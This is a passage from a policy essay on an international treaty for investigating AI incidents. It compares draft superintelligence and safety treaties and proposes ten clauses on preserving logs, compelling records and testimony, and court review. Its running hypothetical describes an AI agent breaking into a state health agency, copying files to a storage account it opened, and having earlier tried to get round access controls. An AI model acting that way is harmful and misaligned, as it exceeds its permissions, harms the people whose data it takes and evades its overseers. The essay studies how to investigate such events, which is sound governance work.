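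However, nothing in the draft obliges a company or an engineer to answer questions. Article IX lets the agency interview researchers and directs states to assist, but sets no penalty for a researcher who stays silent. Inspections also require credible information about "dangerous AI activities", meaning those that substantially raise the risk of superintelligence. An AI agent copying files from State C's health agency might not meet that definition. The treaty agency could perhaps pause the developer's next training run, since Article IV allows that when monitoring reveals worrisome behaviour, but it would have no clear right to find out what had happened.

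*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) used much of the same wording but put the United States and China in charge. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California that has long warned about superintelligence. The council that approves challenge inspections would at first consist of the two countries, and both would have to agree to its decisions, so each could probably block an inspection of its own developers. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the researcher's home state could oversee the interviews. A technical body with a division for consolidating information would share what it learned about declared training runs with Washington and Beijing, but State C would have no equivalent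 right.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty, which would allow development above a computing threshold as long as auditors found the risk acceptable. National AI safety institutes would test models with access to their inner workings, accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. Companies would also have to report incidents, but this requirement would be groundwork for the treaty and not one of its provisions. An institute that judged a model too dangerous would rely on governments to enforce a pause.

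| Text | What the body could demand | From whom | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Reports on how the state applies the convention (Art. 24) | Member states | None stated; members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means (Art. 29) |
| WAICO agreement | Nothing mentioned in Xinhua's account | – | – |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Training code, data access, model copies (Art. IV); interviews (Art. IX); entry to sites (Art. X) | Member states | No permission to train (Art. IV); sanctions or loss of hardware (Art. XI); attack (Art. XII) |
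| Scher and colleagues | Training code, data, model copies (Art. IV); interviews (Art. IX); challenge inspections that the council approves (Art. III) | Member states | No permission to train (Art. IV); sanctions, then other ways of disrupting development |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Model tests, audits, reports on computing use, inspections (Section 2; the proposal has no articles) | Developers and cloud companies, through their governments | A pause that the state enforces |

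### Ten clauses for an incident treaty

A treaty on incidents could leave out most of what makes these drafts hard for governments to accept, such as limits on training and registers of chips, but it would need ten clauses that the drafts mostly lack.

| Clause | Precedent | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and trigger | Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which covers near misses | The body may investigate, on its own initiative or at a member's request, any event in which an AI system, released or not, caused or nearly caused serious harm. |
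| Duty to preserve | The American rule on 25-hour cockpit recorders | A developer shall keep the logs, reasoning transcripts and configuration of any agent that can act on outside systems for one year, or longer if the body so orders. |
| Production of records | Article 47 of the Coal and Steel Community treaty; Article 91 of the EU AI Act | A developer or cloud company shall produce, within ten days of the body's order, any record under its control that bears on the incident, wherever it keeps that record. |
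| Testimony on oath | Article XII of the Boundary Waters Treaty | A person whom the body summons shall answer its questions on oath, and may bring a lawyer but not an employer or an official. |
| Access to the model | Article 92 of the EU AI Act; managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The developer shall let the body run the version involved, with the same instructions, tools and permissions, on the developer's own machines. |
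| Duty to legislate by a date | Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Each state shall have laws in force, on or before the day it ratifies, that apply these duties to persons and companies in its jurisdiction. |
| A court | Article 81 of the Euratom treaty; the International Joint Commission's use of national courts | Each member shall name a court that rules on objections within 14 days and may refuse the body's order only on grounds listed in this treaty. |
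| Confidentiality | The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex; the EU judgment on SEP's gas contract | The body shall not show a developer's record to any government until the developer has had ten days to object in court. |
| Limits on use | Standard 5.12 of Annex 13; *Saunders v. United Kingdom* | No member shall use a witness's testimony, or evidence obtained through it, to prosecute that witness for anything except lying on oath. |
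| Consequence of refusal | Article 101 of the EU AI Act; the inference in William Parker's typewriter case | The court shall fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, plus a daily sum until it complies, and the body may draw an inference from the missing evidence. |

Developers would probably fight hardest over the definition. The words "released or not" would avoid the AI Act's gap for internal tests. The word "serious" would cause arguments, so the drafters could put detailed criteria in an annex, perhaps starting from the eight that Gomez and colleagues proposed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a sensible rule for keeping such details current. Its Article XIV would let the agency's staff change technical definitions with the approval of a majority of the council, but every member would have to accept amendments to the articles. An incident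 treaty should not allow the easier procedure for the ten clauses, or states would worry that a majority could later widen the body's powers over their companies.

The body must be able to act on its own initiative because governments are reluctant to accuse one another. State C might prefer not to complain if it depends on State A for aid or on the developer's services.

The clause on records addresses companies directly because it is meant to meet the *Medellín* test, and the duty to legislate is there in case a court still requires a statute. The phrase "wherever it keeps that record" follows the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that requires communications and cloud providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. Without that phrase, a developer could avoid handing over its logs by moving them to a country outside the treaty.

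Article IX of the superintelligence drafts requires members to pass whatever laws they need to punish forbidden research, but neither version of the article sets a deadline. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* does give states 120 days to find their large clusters of AI chips and move them into declared sites. Requiring states to pass the law before ratifying would delay the treaty's entry into force, perhaps by years, but it would prevent them from becoming members while their companies had no legal obligations to the body.

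The oath clause needs to be paired with a clause against retaliation, and the same draft has a good one. Article X would void any confidentiality agreement to the extent that it prevented a protected disclosure. It would also forbid employers to dismiss, blacklist or sue a witness, and extend this protection to contractors, suppliers and family members. However, it covers only disclosures about breaches of the treaty or risks of human extinction, so an incident treaty would have to extend it to anyone who answers the body's questions.

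The court clause would replace the discretion that American judges have under section 1782 with a closed list of grounds for refusal. These would include legal privilege, irrelevance to the incident, and national security if a minister signed the objection. Trade secrecy would not be on the list, because the confidentiality clause would cover it.

None of these sentences covers disobedience by State A itself, for example if it instructs its court not to sit. The other members would need a consequence for that too. They could agree to treat State A's developers as if they had refused the body's order, which might mean excluding them from government contracts. They could also agree to let a claims commission draw an inference against State A.

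### A log file and a witness under "shall investigate"

The most important evidence in the break-in at State C's health agency would be the log file of every command the agent ran during the task and the testimony of the engineer in State A who set up the run. The developer controls the log file but keeps it on the cloud company's machines in State B.

Suppose that State C learns of the break-in 84 days after it happened, which is how long Australia's government waited to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare portal. Suppose also that the developer deletes agent logs after 90 days, and that all three states have joined a treaty whose only clause on powers is "The body shall investigate serious AI incidents".

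The body writes to the developer on day 86 to ask for the log. On day 89 the developer's lawyers reply that the company is considering the request. On day 90 its systems automatically and permanently delete the log. Nobody has broken a law, because the treaty put no duty on the developer and State A had passed no statute that did.

The cloud company still has network records that would show the addresses the agent's machine sent data to. The company tells the body that its contract forbids disclosing a customer's information without a legal order. State B's government is willing to help, but no law allows it to issue such an order.

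The engineer gets a polite email asking for an interview. She knows that the agent tried to get round access controls in a test two weeks before the break-in. Her lawyer explains that she will face no penalty if she says nothing, but that if she talks her employer can dismiss her and sue her for breach of confidence. She declines. The body could get her account later if she left the company and changed her mind, as the Minsk controller did, but it can't rely on that.

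The body's report would probably contain State C's server logs, the developer's two-page summary, and a note that the developer did not supply the log. State A's regulator might subpoena the company later, but by then the log would no longer exist.

### The same evidence with the ten clauses

Under a treaty with the ten clauses, the log still exists on day 84, because the developer must keep it for a year. On day 86 the body orders the developer to produce the file and orders the cloud company to preserve its copy. The developer objects on day 96, the last day allowed, and tells the court in State A that the file reveals its internal tools and contains other customers' data. The court has until day 110 to decide.

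The judge rules that the developer cannot refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, but lets it mask other customers' data. The body's investigators read the log on day 111. It shows that the agent sent the copied files to a storage account it had opened with another company, and network records from State B confirm the transfer. If that company is in a member state, the body can order it to preserve the files and say who has opened them. State C learns where its data went less than four months after the break-in, though a developer with good lawyers could appeal and delay this by some weeks.

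The log shows what the agent did but not why anyone let it run. On day 115 the body summons the engineer. Her lawyer objects that prosecutors in State C have talked about charging her under its hacking laws. The objection fails because State C has promised not to use her answers, or anything learned from them, against her. State C loses a possible prosecution by making that promise. She testifies on oath before a judge in State A, with her lawyer present but not her employer, and describes the earlier test. She says her manager knew about the test and approved the run.

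The body then orders the developer to produce the test record and the manager's messages. The record confirms the engineer's account of the test. The messages show that the manager had asked for a fix and that a colleague had marked it as done, which the engineer didn't know. The body would next want to summon the manager and the colleague.

The body could still fail to get her testimony. She might have moved to a country outside the treaty before the summons reached her, or a minister in State A might certify that the run was part of a military contract. She might also lie, although the documents would make that riskier. Above all, the clauses would work only if State A's legislature had passed the law and its judges applied it to a major local employer.

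### If State A stays out

Suppose States B and C have joined the ten-clause treaty but State A has not. State A's law doesn't require the developer to keep its logs, and a court there has no reason to enforce the body's order. The developer can ignore the order, and its lawyers might advise it to.

The log file is on a machine in State B, however, and the treaty binds the cloud company there. On day 86 the body orders the cloud company to copy the file before the developer's systems delete it, and the company complies that afternoon. But many business customers encrypt their data and keep the keys themselves. If the developer has done so, the body can't read the copy. It does get the network records, so it can probably trace the stolen files, but it still doesn't know which instructions the agent was following.

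State A could block even that. The biggest cloud companies are American, so if State A were the United States, it could order the company's head office to refuse, and the local subsidiary would then have to break one country's law or the other's. State B might fine the subsidiary, but it would risk the company building its next data centre elsewhere.

The body will almost certainly not get the engineer's testimony, because no court in State A will summon her on its behalf. If State A were the United States, State C could ask for her testimony under section 1782, but only for use before something like a claims commission. States B and C could serve her with a summons if she visited. She could volunteer an interview by video, but the treaty's ban on retaliation would not bind her employer in State A.

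The members have more influence through trade than through their courts. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states' AI regulation, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. States B and C could do something similar on a smaller scale by making the ten clauses a contractual condition of market access. A developer that wanted access to those markets would then hand over the log and the key, and might tell the engineer to give an interview, though not on oath.

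### The case against strong powers

The most serious objection is that the states whose membership matters most would not join. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in 2025 to accept the treaty they propose. Governments also refused the WHO a right of access after a pandemic that killed millions. A body with limited powers and American membership might learn more from willing developers than a powerful body could without the United States.

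Supporters of strong powers can reply that an incident treaty would ask for much less than a ban on training, and that it could grow in stages. The framework treaty and protocols that Völkerrechtsblog recommends would let cautious states join first and accept compulsory powers later. But a home state could remain at the first stage for good, as some states have done by staying out of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties had worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. That finding is a reason to prefer a smaller group of states with large markets over a universal treaty without penalties, although it comes from treaties on other subjects.

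If negotiators could get only one of the ten clauses at the start, the duty to preserve evidence would be the best choice. It would place little burden on developers and reveal none of their secrets. The evidence would still exist if a state joined later or a court ruled late.

Leaks are also a danger, and Scher and colleagues list them among the drawbacks of their plan. A body that collected reasoning transcripts and descriptions of unfixed faults would attract spies. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Article IV of Scher and colleagues' plan partly addresses this danger by forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices away from the training site. An incident body could follow the same rule and read nearly everything on the developer's premises, but its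 investigators would then depend on the developer's computers and search tools, which caused some of METR's difficulties at OpenAI. The body would probably need its own copies of the few records that decide a case.

Governments could also misuse the powers against researchers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let its agency monitor the whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted topics, while the corresponding line in Scher and colleagues mentions only their employment status. An incident body would not need to monitor either, because it has to find a witness only after an incident. A judge in the witness's own country would hear any objection to the summons.

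Developers might also report fewer incidents if every report could lead to a summons. To avoid a similar problem, American aviation regulators have NASA, which can't punish anyone, collect pilots' confidential reports of mistakes. The regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it didn't involve an accident or a crime. An AI treaty could likewise exempt developers that report promptly from fines for the fault itself, while still requiring them to produce their records.

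The bargain would work only if developers were worse off hiding an incident than reporting it, so the body would need other ways to find out. Victims, cloud companies and employees could report to it directly, and it could open cases on its own initiative. Voluntary reporting has not been especially prompt, as Australia found.

The power to compel records and testimony would probably change what people write down, whatever the treaty said about reporting. A developer can't easily stop its AI agents from producing logs, and the treaty would require it to keep them. But managers who expected a summons might settle difficult questions by telephone instead of in writing, so the body would need engineers' testimony even more.
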